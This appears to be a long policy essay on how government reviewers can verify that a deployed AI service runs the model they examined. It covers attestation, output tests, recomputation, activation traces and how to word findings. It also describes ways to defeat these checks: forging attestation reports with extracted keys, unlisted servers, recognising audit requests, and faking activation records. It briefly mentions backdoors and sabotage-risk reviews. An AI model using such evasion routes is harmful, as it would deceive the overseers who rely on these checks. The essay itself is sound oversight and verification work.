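Trusted builds and outside hash checks seem to work well for machines that run the same program for months or years. They are harder to apply to an AI service that may change several times a week and runs in buildings its owner controls.

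### TikTok and Oracle

TikTok's arrangement with the American software company Oracle is closer to what an AI service would need, since TikTok's app and servers change constantly. The American government worried that China could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect data or influence what Americans saw. RAND's *Could Time Be Up for TikTok?* (2020) argued that Oracle should review the source code and also control the update process, so that only reviewed updates could reach American users.

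TikTok later proposed a similar arrangement. Oracle would compile the app and deliver it to the app stores, CyberScoop reported, so that the code on users' phones would be the code Oracle had reviewed. Oracle would also have to inspect and approve server code before it could run. Under this arrangement, the developer can't install changes without the reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for unapproved changes afterwards.

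Reviewing the code was the difficult part. Complete Music Update (2024) quotes a court declaration in which David Newman, a Justice Department official, said ByteDance had put TikTok's source code at 2 billion lines. That is about 40 times as much as Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly. Finishing in three years would take about 1,600 full-time reviewers, each reading 200 lines an hour, so Oracle must have been counting on software to do most of the reading. TikTok described the process as including "technology or human review".

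TikTok (2025) said that Oracle's build process helped ensure that the reviewed code was the same as the code in service. This is the company's own account, and there seems to be no official public record of the results like the one for Huawei. After a 2026 deal moved TikTok's American business into a new company, Oracle became its "Trusted Security Partner". Four months later, Senator Ed Markey complained that the company had released little information about how its safeguards would work.

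Urgent repairs are a particular problem because they leave little time for review. Senator Markey's office asked how TikTok would combine thorough code review with the need to install security patches quickly. An attacker could hide malicious code in such a patch, knowing that reviewers would be under pressure to approve it. Repairs made in good faith can also create security risks. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, when Huawei fixed a serious flaw in 2019, it added a command that switched off other protections.

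An AI developer's serving software is probably far smaller than TikTok's code, so reviewers might be able to keep up with it. But Oracle's method covers only source code. If the developer installed new weights every week, the reviewers could confirm that each new file was in service long before they finished testing it.

### Remote attestation step by step

Reviewers can't inspect every server's storage in person, but remote attestation lets a chip in the server report what the server has loaded.

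**Measured start-up.** When the server is switched on, a small program built into the chip hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip combines the hashes in a protected register, m:

m ← H(m, hash of the next program)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If anyone changes a program in the sequence, the register's final value will be different. The weights are data, so the last program in the sequence has to hash them too, which takes about eight minutes for a terabyte at 2 gigabytes a second.

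**Signed report.** The reviewers send the server a random number. The chip signs a report containing m along with the random number and a new encryption key. It signs with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old report. The chip's manufacturer provides a certificate for the signing key.

The reviewers calculate what m should be from the programs and weights they approved, then compare the result with the report. They can do this only if they have the exact files that the server loads, which is why they need the reproducible builds and the chain of commitments.

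The developer stores the weights encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to a server whose report matches.

The last step protects weights from thieves, but it doesn't constrain the developer, which may have kept an unencrypted copy. The developer could run the same weights on another server with different filters. The check therefore has to start with the user's device. If the device encrypts each request with the key in the report, only a server that has passed the check can read it.

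Apple used this approach for Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a hash of every software version it puts into service, using a public log designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it. Private Cloud Compute is good evidence that remote attestation can work in a large commercial service. But Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and writes the software on the phone, so users still depend on Apple's honesty about all three.

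*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, applies attestation to testing in a sealed environment. The computer runs the auditor's test on the developer's model and signs a report that links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the test program. A user could later check that a service is running a model with the same hash. The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 in protected areas on Amazon's servers. These areas couldn't use AI accelerators, so the prototype would be far too slow for a frontier service.

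Protection slows accelerators much less. When Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024, turning on its protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and the effect almost disappeared for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data travelling to and from the chip. If a developer ran 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a 7% loss would cost about $50,000 a day. However, Zhu and colleagues tested single chips, while a frontier model needs many chips that constantly exchange data.

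### When the developer owns the chips

Manufacturers designed these protections mainly to guard cloud customers against hackers and dishonest administrators. In a government review, the party under review may own the building and have months of unsupervised access to the hardware.

In 2025, several research teams defeated the protections of Intel and AMD processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. One attack, called TEE.fail, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys that sign attestation reports. It could also make unprotected work on Nvidia accelerators look protected. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind.

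A developer that extracted the signing key from one processor could forge valid reports for its whole service, whatever software the servers were running. It could buy that processor separately and extract the key elsewhere, without tampering with any server that reviewers might inspect. Reviewers should therefore accept reports only from individual chips that they have examined and listed.

A report from a chip in the developer's possession still helps reviewers check for mistakes and carelessness, because a developer wouldn't extract the chip's signing key by accident. Reviewers need additional protection against a developer who is trying to deceive them.

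Someone other than the developer could put the servers in sealed cases that reveal any attempt to open them. Apple photographs the components of its servers in detail during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. Its staff check the servers again on arrival at the data centre, and an outside observer watches part of the process. According to Baker and colleagues, tamper-proof cases that would satisfy rival states still have to be designed and built.

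Reviewers could open and inspect a random sample of servers. This works best if the developer would have to tamper with many servers to cheat, and a similar condition applies to repeating segments of training. Cankaya doubts that seals and inspections can provide full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, so he assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards.

Reviewers could use independent hardware to avoid relying on the developer's chips. Cankaya proposes placing simple devices on the network cables to record hashes of the data passing through, while the developer keeps the data. Reviewers later choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer must submit the matching data to a sealed computing room. Separate computers there rerun the work and check whether the declared model would have produced the recorded output. To make a false report, a cheat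 would have to defeat several devices from different suppliers at once.

Cankaya wants such a system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built it at scale. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend a similar combination of purpose-built monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that states can't currently verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

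More monitoring also means more false alarms. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and that a dishonest developer could use such accidents as an excuse. The rules for handling a mismatch should therefore specify what extra data the developer must show if its first explanation fails.

### From reviewed source to a live server

Suppose reviewers have examined a model's 16-bit weights and the source code of its serving software, and the developer now wants to serve an 8-bit version. To connect their review to a user's conversation, the reviewers need to verify every step between the files they examined and the software that answers the user, including the conversion to 8 bits.

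| Link | How reviewers check it | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to serving program | Compile the code and compare the result bit for bit | Closed-source compilers and the chips' built-in software |
| 16-bit weights to 8-bit weights | Rerun the conversion, compare hashes and test the 8-bit version | Very little, if the reviewers use their own computers |
| Separate files to release list | Trace each file to the review, then sign the list together with the developer | That the list includes every filter, add-on and model in use |
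| Release list to server at start-up | Compare a signed report from a listed chip with the expected value | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the signing key |
| Server at start-up to the same server a week later | Confirm that the software blocks remote logins and loads new files only on restart | That nobody has exploited a flaw in the running software |
| User to server | Have the user's app encrypt each request with the key in the report | The app, and that the developer has no other servers answering users |

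Reviewers can use ordinary computers to check the links from the source code and the original weights to the release list. An honest developer would also benefit from having records of these links. Anyone who compared the release list with the files on the servers would notice if a deployment script had loaded an old checkpoint. A careless developer might need months to produce the records, but would not need new technology.

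A deceptive developer would probably leave those links alone and cheat closer to the user. It could keep 100 servers that pass every check and use other servers, which the reviewers have never seen, to answer most requests. The user's app can prevent this only if someone other than the developer has checked it. People who use the model through a browser or an API generally connect to the developer's own entry servers, which can forward their requests anywhere. The developer's staff may also use internal versions of the model on servers that aren't on any list.

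Reviewers can look for unlisted servers by comparing the listed servers' capacity with customers' use. If the listed servers can generate at most 5 billion tokens a day and the developer bills customers for 8 billion, at least 3 billion came from other servers. But this comparison would not reveal a small group of unlisted servers reserved for a few customers, because the listed servers could easily have handled those customers' traffic too.

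## Checking the running service by its outputs

A signed report from a listed server doesn't help if another server answers the user. Reviewers can also collect the answers that users receive and check whether the reviewed copy of the model could have produced them.

Reviewers need to compare many answers statistically, or have enough information about each answer to recompute it, because a language model may answer the same question differently every time. It normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and rounding differences between machines can also change the text.

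### Comparing two sets of answers

In a statistical test, reviewers send the same prompts to the service and the reviewed copy and collect several answers from each. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the copy's answers as closely as the copy's answers resemble each other.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then calculated

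distance = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

Suppose two answers from the reviewed copy match at 6 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches an answer from the service at only 4. The distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. For two identical models, it would be close to zero. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets of answers from the reference model.

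The test used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with about 10 continuations of each, and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm. Under these conditions, its median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a watermark to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It had a better than even chance of detecting a small amount of fine-tuning, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia.

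In the summer of 2024, the researchers tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven deviated from the published weights, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers and one of the few to pass every test, but the researchers say they told none of the providers about the work before publishing it.

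Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that when a service fails a test, its text alone can't prove which part of the service is responsible or whether anyone changed it on purpose. An average can also hide occasional large deviations, which might happen if a few servers run a different version. For this reason, Wu and colleagues also had services write long passages and looked at the most extreme results from 20 runs. In services with pronounced extremes, success on a test of long command-line tasks fell as the tasks gave the model more opportunities to go wrong. Reviewers should therefore repeat their tests at different times and look at the worst results as well as the average.

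### What reviewers can do with the weights

An ordinary customer can run the test on a Llama service because the reference weights are public. Customers of a closed frontier model have no independent reference. They can compare today's answers with last month's, or a reseller's answers with the developer's own, but neither comparison shows whether the developer is serving the model that reviewers examined. On-site reviewers can collect answers through ordinary accounts outside the review room, then bring the text in and compare it with the copy of the model they reviewed.

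They can also use tests that need the model's probabilities. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each prompt to the service once and collected many answers, typically 100, from the reference model. They scored each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its words tended to fall. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of those scores. Over many prompts, its positions should spread evenly, and a cluster at one end suggests that the service runs something else.

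With the same number of requests to the service, this rank-based test outperformed Gao and colleagues' test in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried. It also uses prompts that resemble normal traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and switch to the right model. But it didn't reliably distinguish 8-bit weights from the originals.

Another kind of test looks for a model's characteristic mistakes. A model might always give 1887 as the opening year of a minor bridge that opened in 1891, and few other models would give the same wrong date. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects questions about facts near the edge of a model's knowledge, keeps only those that the reference model answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly, and counts how often the service gives a different answer.

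The test caught all 155 substitutions in which one commercial model stood in for another of the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the correct model or in 30 more with different settings, although 46 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. Of 28 services on six platforms that resell other companies' models, 7 failed the test. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

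This check is useful for a customer who suspects a reseller of supplying a cheap model. It seems less useful to a government reviewer, who may worry more that the developer has trained the reviewed model further. A slightly retrained copy would probably give the same wrong date for the bridge.

### Recomputing an answer

Reviewers who hold the weights can also check individual answers, if the service records how it produced them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, take advantage of the fact that a computer's random choices aren't really random. They come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. Many serving programs choose the next token by calculating, for every token i in the vocabulary,

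scoreᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

and picking the token with the highest score. Here ℓᵢ is the model's preference for the token, gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness affects the choice.

Reviewers run the recorded prompt and answer through the committed weights and generate the same random numbers from the same seed. They should then pick the same tokens as in the recorded answer. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When one doesn't match, the reviewers calculate the gap in score between the token they would have picked and the recorded token. If "river" scores 9.2 and the recorded "stream" scores 9.1, rounding could explain the difference, but a gap of 5 would be very suspicious.

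Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps almost perfectly separated a model with 4-bit weights from the original. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, roughly 1,000 to 5,000 when the service stored only its memory of the conversation at lower precision.

Using the seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, reviewers could measure how unlikely the recorded tokens are under the reference model, but a cheating developer can adjust the temperature of a worse model until its tokens are equally unlikely on average. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler test did almost no better than chance, while their seed-based test still worked. However, a developer that was free to choose the seed could try several until the model gave an answer the developer liked. To prevent this, reviewers could require the developer to derive each seed from the request and a number supplied by the reviewers.

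At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so an auditor doesn't need a seed to reproduce its output. An outside auditor can use this to check a service that runs a public model. But a dishonest provider could use the right model for requests at temperature zero and another model for all other requests.

Recomputation would also help honest developers find faults in their own services. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Comparing the hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it was in the software that chose the tokens.

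With the largest model tested, which had 30 billion weights, the method missed some small changes when the reviewers' chips differed from the provider's, but it caught them when the hardware and software matched. Reviewers should therefore use the same type of server as the service. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on services that speed up their answers by using a small model to draft tokens and a large one to check them, though they propose a way to do it.

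### Traces of the model's activations

Two slightly different models will usually choose the same token, so tokens reveal little about the computation that produced them. The models' activations still differ, and recording part of them allows a much quicker check. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations by multiplying them by a random table of numbers that both sides know. With these compressed activations, they could detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens.

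*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest activations, which rounding affects least. After every 32 tokens, the service records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and their positions, encoded in 258 bytes. At the earlier example's capacity of 5 billion tokens a day, these records would take about 40 gigabytes a day. Storing all the final-layer activations would take about 41 terabytes a day, even for a model with only 8 billion weights.

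The reviewers recompute the values and compare them with the record. One check counts how many values differ in the part of the stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches out of 128, and Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. When they secretly told the model to praise tacos in every answer, there were at least 67. Their method made no errors in tests that changed the model, changed the prompt or lowered the precision from 32 bits to 16, but they expect it to have more trouble with 8-bit calculations, small changes to a prompt and light fine-tuning.

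A developer could also get around this check by writing an answer with an unreviewed model, running the text through the reviewed model, and recording the activations. Every value would be correct, even though the reviewed model had only read the answer. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the check still removes the main financial reason to cheat, because the provider has to pay to run the reviewed model anyway. That may deter a company trying to save money, but probably not one trying to hide what its service does. Checking the tokens against the seed closes this loophole, so reviewers should use both methods.

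Both are fast because the model can process all the tokens in a finished answer together instead of generating them one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on computers whose owners didn't have to trust one another. The project used Ong and colleagues' method to check the answers those computers generated, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The owners didn't know which answers would be checked, and they lost money if one failed.

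A government could check a random 0.1% of the service's 5 billion tokens a day for about $25 a day, if each million tokens cost $5 to process. Reading the prompts would add to this cost, and prompts are often much longer than answers.

The developer must keep the complete input for each sampled request, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and the results of any tools the model used. These records would include users' conversations, which raises a privacy problem. The reviewers could run the comparison in a sealed environment that shows them only the gaps and mismatches, and open a conversation only if its answer fails the comparison.

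### Recording traffic at the data centre

If the developer keeps the records, it can leave some out. To prevent this, the recording devices that Cankaya proposes for the network cables would send the reviewers hashes of the traffic, and the reviewers would notice if the hashes stopped arriving.

Cankaya wants the devices to identify every individual computation, because a data centre could report the right total amount of computing for answering users while running an unapproved model. Reviewers could use the full record to find out which model had answered which request and on which machine.

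The devices might also leak the developer's secrets. Cankaya proposes sending the developer a copy of everything the devices transmit, so that the developer can recompute the hashes and check that nothing has been added. The conversations never leave the building, even encrypted.

A cheat could buy the same devices and practise attacking them in private, but its attacks would have to succeed every time, because the reviewers need only one good detection. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography to decide how much checking is enough. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. A 10% chance of detection is enough if that loss would be more than ten times the expected gain. This works only if the penalty is credible, which may be hard to arrange between rival states.

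The devices record only what passes through the cables they are attached to, so somebody has to inspect the wiring and watch for new connections. The devices would not detect an unlisted server in another building.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone did a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the calculation. In principle, the developer could attach one to every answer to show that it came from the committed weights. Nobody would need to see the weights, and the developer couldn't pass off a small deviation as rounding error. But generating the proof takes far longer than generating the answer.

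| Model | Weights | Published proving time |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, which classifies images | Under 0.1 billion | 41 minutes per prediction |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 44 minutes per token |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 13 minutes per token, plus 16 minutes for a commitment |

The 13-billion-weight model has the shorter proving time because researchers designed its proof system for language models, while the 7-billion-weight model's figure comes from a general-purpose system. Even at 13 minutes per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 1.7 hours per token.

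According to Ong and colleagues, most proof systems also require developers to rewrite the model in a restricted mathematical form, which makes its answers worse and prevents developers from using ordinary fast serving software. Like proofs of training, these proofs would mainly help rival states. Cankaya would use them in place of his sealed computing room if they became practical.

### How many requests to check

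Suppose a developer sends 1% of requests to another model, and reviewers can recognise any answer that model writes. The formula for sampling documents applies here too: a random sample of 299 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of these answers. If the developer sends only 0.1% to the other model, the reviewers need 2,995 requests for the same chance. These sample sizes work whether the service handles a million requests or a billion.

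False alarms can undermine an output check. If the check wrongly flags one legitimate answer in 1,000, a sample of 2,995 legitimate answers has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Reviewers looking for rare substitutions therefore need a second, stricter check for every answer that fails the first.

Tests that combine many answers into one result are worse at detecting partial substitution, because answers from the genuine model dilute the evidence. Fang and colleagues reached a 95% detection rate in simulations when 15% of requests went to another model. That is good for an outsider with no access to the service's records, but a developer that diverted 1% of its traffic would probably go undetected.

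If the developer recognises the reviewers' requests and always answers them with the reviewed model, 299 requests will find nothing, and sending more will not help. Wu and colleagues explain that a fixed list of public questions is especially easy to beat, since the provider only has to look up each request in the list. Secret questions last longer but can leak or become recognisable. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions with few resources, but they accept that their method isn't secure against a provider that recognises every one.

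Reviewers can avoid this problem by sending no test requests. They can wait until the service has answered its real users and committed to the records, and only then choose which answers to recompute. The developer can't treat the sampled requests differently, because nobody has chosen them when the service answers. This is the main advantage of recomputation over statistical tests, and the reason to insist on complete records.

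If the substitute model is nearly identical to the original, reviewers may recognise few of its answers. If they can recognise only one in ten, they need 2,995 requests to catch a developer that diverts 1% of requests, the same number that a perfect check needs to catch a diversion of 0.1%. With a closer match, they might never recognise any. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CertClaim* that an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test did worse than chance at separating the model Qwen3.5-27B from a copy altered to stop it refusing requests. This alteration would matter a great deal to a safety reviewer, but it barely affects how a model continues a Wikipedia article. Reviewers should therefore include prompts on the subjects they care about, such as requests the model ought to refuse.

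A backdoor is even harder to detect from the answers. Comparing activations could reveal that the weights have changed, but only if the activations differ by more than they normally would between machines. If the service uses the software that He and colleagues developed to make results repeatable, and reviewers run it on the same type of chip, those normal differences disappear. Any mismatch in the recomputed numbers would then need an explanation. The software slows the service down, but this may be worth it for reviewers worried about small, deliberate changes.

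A developer could give a substitute model to only 20 of its 10,000 business customers. If those 20 together send one in every 100,000 requests, reviewers who sample requests at random need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of including one from that group. Choosing customers at random and then checking some of each one's requests would work much better, because a sample of 1,497 customers has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20. This requires an accurate customer list, which the reviewers could compare with the company's billing records. Test accounts would reveal the substitute only if the developer happened to give it to one of them.

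### When an honest service fails the test

A service can also fail the check because the developer made a permitted change, such as adding a sentence to the hidden instructions, turning off the model's written reasoning to save time, or switching to an approved 8-bit version. These changes alter the answers, so a sensitive test will detect them.

Lu and colleagues studied this in services that sell coding agents. They ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its model card or common practice allows, and tested each with six existing methods. All six wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. When the researchers turned off the model's reasoning, Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test wrongly flagged the service every time. The test based on characteristic mistakes did so in 67.5% of audits in another permitted configuration.

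Collecting more evidence made the problem worse. When Lu and colleagues ran the test on their own measurements with only one reference configuration, it wrongly flagged honest services running open models in 23.7% of audits with one batch of tasks and 37.0% with four. The test detects any difference from the reference, including one caused only by a different configuration, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect.

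Allowing a larger difference doesn't solve the problem either, because some permitted changes affected the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a modified copy did. On a standardised scale, three permitted configurations were typically 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three modified copies were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. With a tolerance wide enough to pass all the honest services, the check detected only 26.3% of the substitutes.

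Lu and colleagues' remedy is a "deployment contract", which lists every configuration the provider may use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one beforehand to learn how it normally behaves, and rejects the service only if none of them fits. One configuration has to explain all the evidence. Suppose a service's writing style fits the version with reasoning turned on, but its answers to factual questions fit only the version with reasoning turned off. If the auditor checked style and facts separately, the service would pass both. Under the contract it fails, because no permitted configuration produces that combination. (Gao and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by accepting either 32-bit or 16-bit weights.)

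This method kept the false-alarm rate within the intended limit in all 18 settings tested, which covered eight models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97% of substitutions on average. It was weakest when the substitute was a blend of the claimed model and a close relative. Lu and colleagues chose the permitted configurations and the substitutes, so a developer that designed a substitute to beat the method might evade detection more often.

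In a government review, the release list could serve as the contract. The developer would list each permitted combination of weights, instructions, precision and filters, and the reviewers would run the reviewed copy in each one. They should keep the list short, because every extra entry takes time to test and gives a dishonest developer another version to imitate. The method assumes that the service stays in one configuration throughout an audit, so the developer would have to announce any change or postpone it until the audit ended.

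Recomputation deals with permitted changes more directly. The developer records which entry on the release list handled each request, and the reviewers recompute the answer with that entry. If a filter then blocked or replaced the answer, the reviewers also need the original text to check the model and the filter separately. An honest developer that forgets to record a change will still fail the check, but its engineers should be able to identify the missing entry and show that it reproduces the answers.

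### Choosing a method

| Method | What the developer must provide | Cost | What it catches | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers | A reference copy | Under $1 per audit in the 2024 trials | Different models and many changes of precision | Small or partial substitutions |
| Rank-based test | The reference weights | One request per prompt, plus about 100 answers from the reviewed copy | Altered models, including some mixed with the original | 8-bit versions |
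| Characteristic mistakes | Nothing beyond normal access | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra | Unrelated or cheaper models | Retrained copies of the same model |
| Deployment contract | A list of permitted configurations | Test runs in every configuration | Most substitutes, with few false accusations | Blends with a close relative |
| Recomputing tokens | Weights, seeds and complete records | One quick pass over each sampled answer | Faulty software, wrong settings and other models | Requests missing from the records |
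| Activation traces | Modified serving software | About 8 bytes of storage per token | Changed weights, prompts or precision, often within a few tokens | Text written by another model |
| Network recording | Access to cables and guarded equipment | A target of under 10% of the hardware's cost | Omitted or altered records | Servers without a recording device |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof with each answer | At least 13 minutes per token for 13 billion weights | Any departure from the proven calculation | Answers sent without a proof |

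Reviewers who mainly expect mistakes can cheaply run one of the first four tests every week and ask the developer to explain any failure. If they suspect deception, they should focus on getting complete records and recomputing answers chosen after the service has produced them. They can still run the cheap tests from ordinary accounts, which a developer that has falsified its records would also have to recognise to avoid being caught.

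## Reporting the findings and keeping them current

Most people who rely on a review will see only the reviewers' report, not the evidence behind it. Even if every test was sound, the report can mislead them by omitting which files the reviewers examined, what the developer refused to show, or how far the findings depend on the developer's honesty.

### Wording a finding

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. A developer might assume, for example, that it has thought of every serious threat, that its test tasks resemble the real danger, and that its testers have brought out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think many such assumptions can't currently be well justified. Government reviewers make the same assumptions, so they should state them too.

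Suppose reviewers spend three weeks on an invented Model A. An overstated finding might read:

> Government reviewers have verified that Model A cannot carry out cyberattacks. They confirmed that its weights came from the declared training and that the public service runs the model they tested.

A better finding from the same evidence is longer:

> From 3 to 21 May 2027, reviewers examined Model A, version 4.2, at the developer's offices. Annex 1 gives the hashes of the weights, the training code and the release list. The reviewers repeated the whole final fine-tuning stage and 60 of the 10,000 earlier training segments, which they chose at random after the developer had submitted its hashes. Every result was within the agreed limit. If 100 of the earlier segments were false, this check had only a 45% chance of including at least one. With its filters off, its refusals removed and some fine-tuning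 on correct examples, the model solved none of 100 hacking tasks that would each take a specialist up to a day. The reviewers did not test longer tasks. On 19 May, they picked 40 servers at random from the developer's list of 2,000, and all 40 held the files on the release list. They relied on the developer's statement that no other servers serve the public. The developer refused access to versions adapted for individual customers, so these findings do not cover them. The reviewers have high confidence that Model A could not do the tested tasks, moderate confidence that its weights came from the declared training, and low confidence that every user receives this version. The findings lapse on 21 November 2027, or earlier if the developer changes anything on the release list.

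The overstated version turns 100 failed tasks into a claim about all cyberattacks. Even on similar tasks, a model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 in a row. Similarly, if 140 of the 2,000 servers ran something else, the server check's random sample of 40 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. The overstated version also leaves out that the reviewers were refused access, so a business customer with an adapted version might wrongly assume that they had tested it.

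Officials will want something shorter to quote, and the reviewers should write it themselves. For example, they could say that version 4.2 failed every hacking task they gave it, but that they couldn't confirm that all customers use that version.

Reviewers also need to distinguish a weak argument from a false conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which is different from concluding that the risk was high.

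### Levels of assurance

Reviewers should also state in a finding what kind of dishonesty the review could have caught. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) defined by Brundage and colleagues are a useful shorthand for this.

| Level | What it requires | What it can rule out | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly API access and information from the company, usually about one system | Some honest mistakes | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
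| AAL-2 | Internal documents, staff interviews and a look at risks across the company | Much negligence and selective reporting | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access and fewer unchecked assumptions about the company's systems and procedures | Many kinds of deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence that the conclusions no longer depend on the company's honesty | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

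METR's access to Anthropic since October 2026 and OpenAI's November agreements could allow audits at the second level, because they include internal material and some contact with staff. But an audit reaches that level only if the assessors use the access to check the company's claims.

Early reviews depended heavily on the developer's honesty. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on, sent it written questions, and interviewed key employees. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. But all its non-public evidence came from Anthropic's documents and answers. A developer could have withheld a document or lied on the checklist with little chance of METR noticing.

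Each level describes a whole audit, so a single label could mislead readers of a review of weights and code. In the Model A example, the reviewers repeated parts of the training themselves but relied on the developer for the list of servers. The evidence about the weights is therefore harder to fake than the evidence about the service. Reviewers should say how much each finding depends on the developer's honesty.

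### Who decides what the public sees

Assessors who work by agreement must negotiate what they may publish. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that could help people misuse its models and commercially sensitive text of too little public benefit. METR saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had redacted, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound and outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It told readers that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, and that the only redacted information material to its assessment was some details about differences between models. This helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction covers a supplier's name or the main weakness in the argument.

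The 2026 terms were looser. Anthropic gave similar reasons for redacting its report on Claude Opus 4.6 but promised the full text only to some external reviewers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, also allows redactions to protect details about the organisations Anthropic works with. The policy describes outside review of the company's risk reports as an aim.

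When Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review but had not used it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic did use its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of one section with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review included the criticism that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and deserves credit for publishing them, but a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer.

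Developers also need a chance to correct factual errors before publication, though this can turn into pressure to soften the conclusions. An early draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report, which is good, but readers of the final review saw only those that remained. METR (2026) published two versions of its next review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for expected changes, and recommended the first to readers. Government reviewers could do the same.

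Information from staff is harder to control. METR tried to mark any conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, but it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Its 2026 review also used non-public information from an earlier review. An assessor can't forget what it has learned, so the agreement should say whether it may use that information in later reviews of the same company. Reports should also avoid details that would identify an employee who spoke in confidence, which in a small team could include a job title.

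### What a government can publish or must pass on

A government reviewer could normally publish the model's name and version, the dates, the tests and their general results, the level of assurance, and any access the developer refused. It could also publish the hash of the weights, because nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Publishing a hash of hidden instructions is riskier, because they may be short enough for an outsider to guess, and a matching hash would confirm the guess. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the instructions before hashing them.

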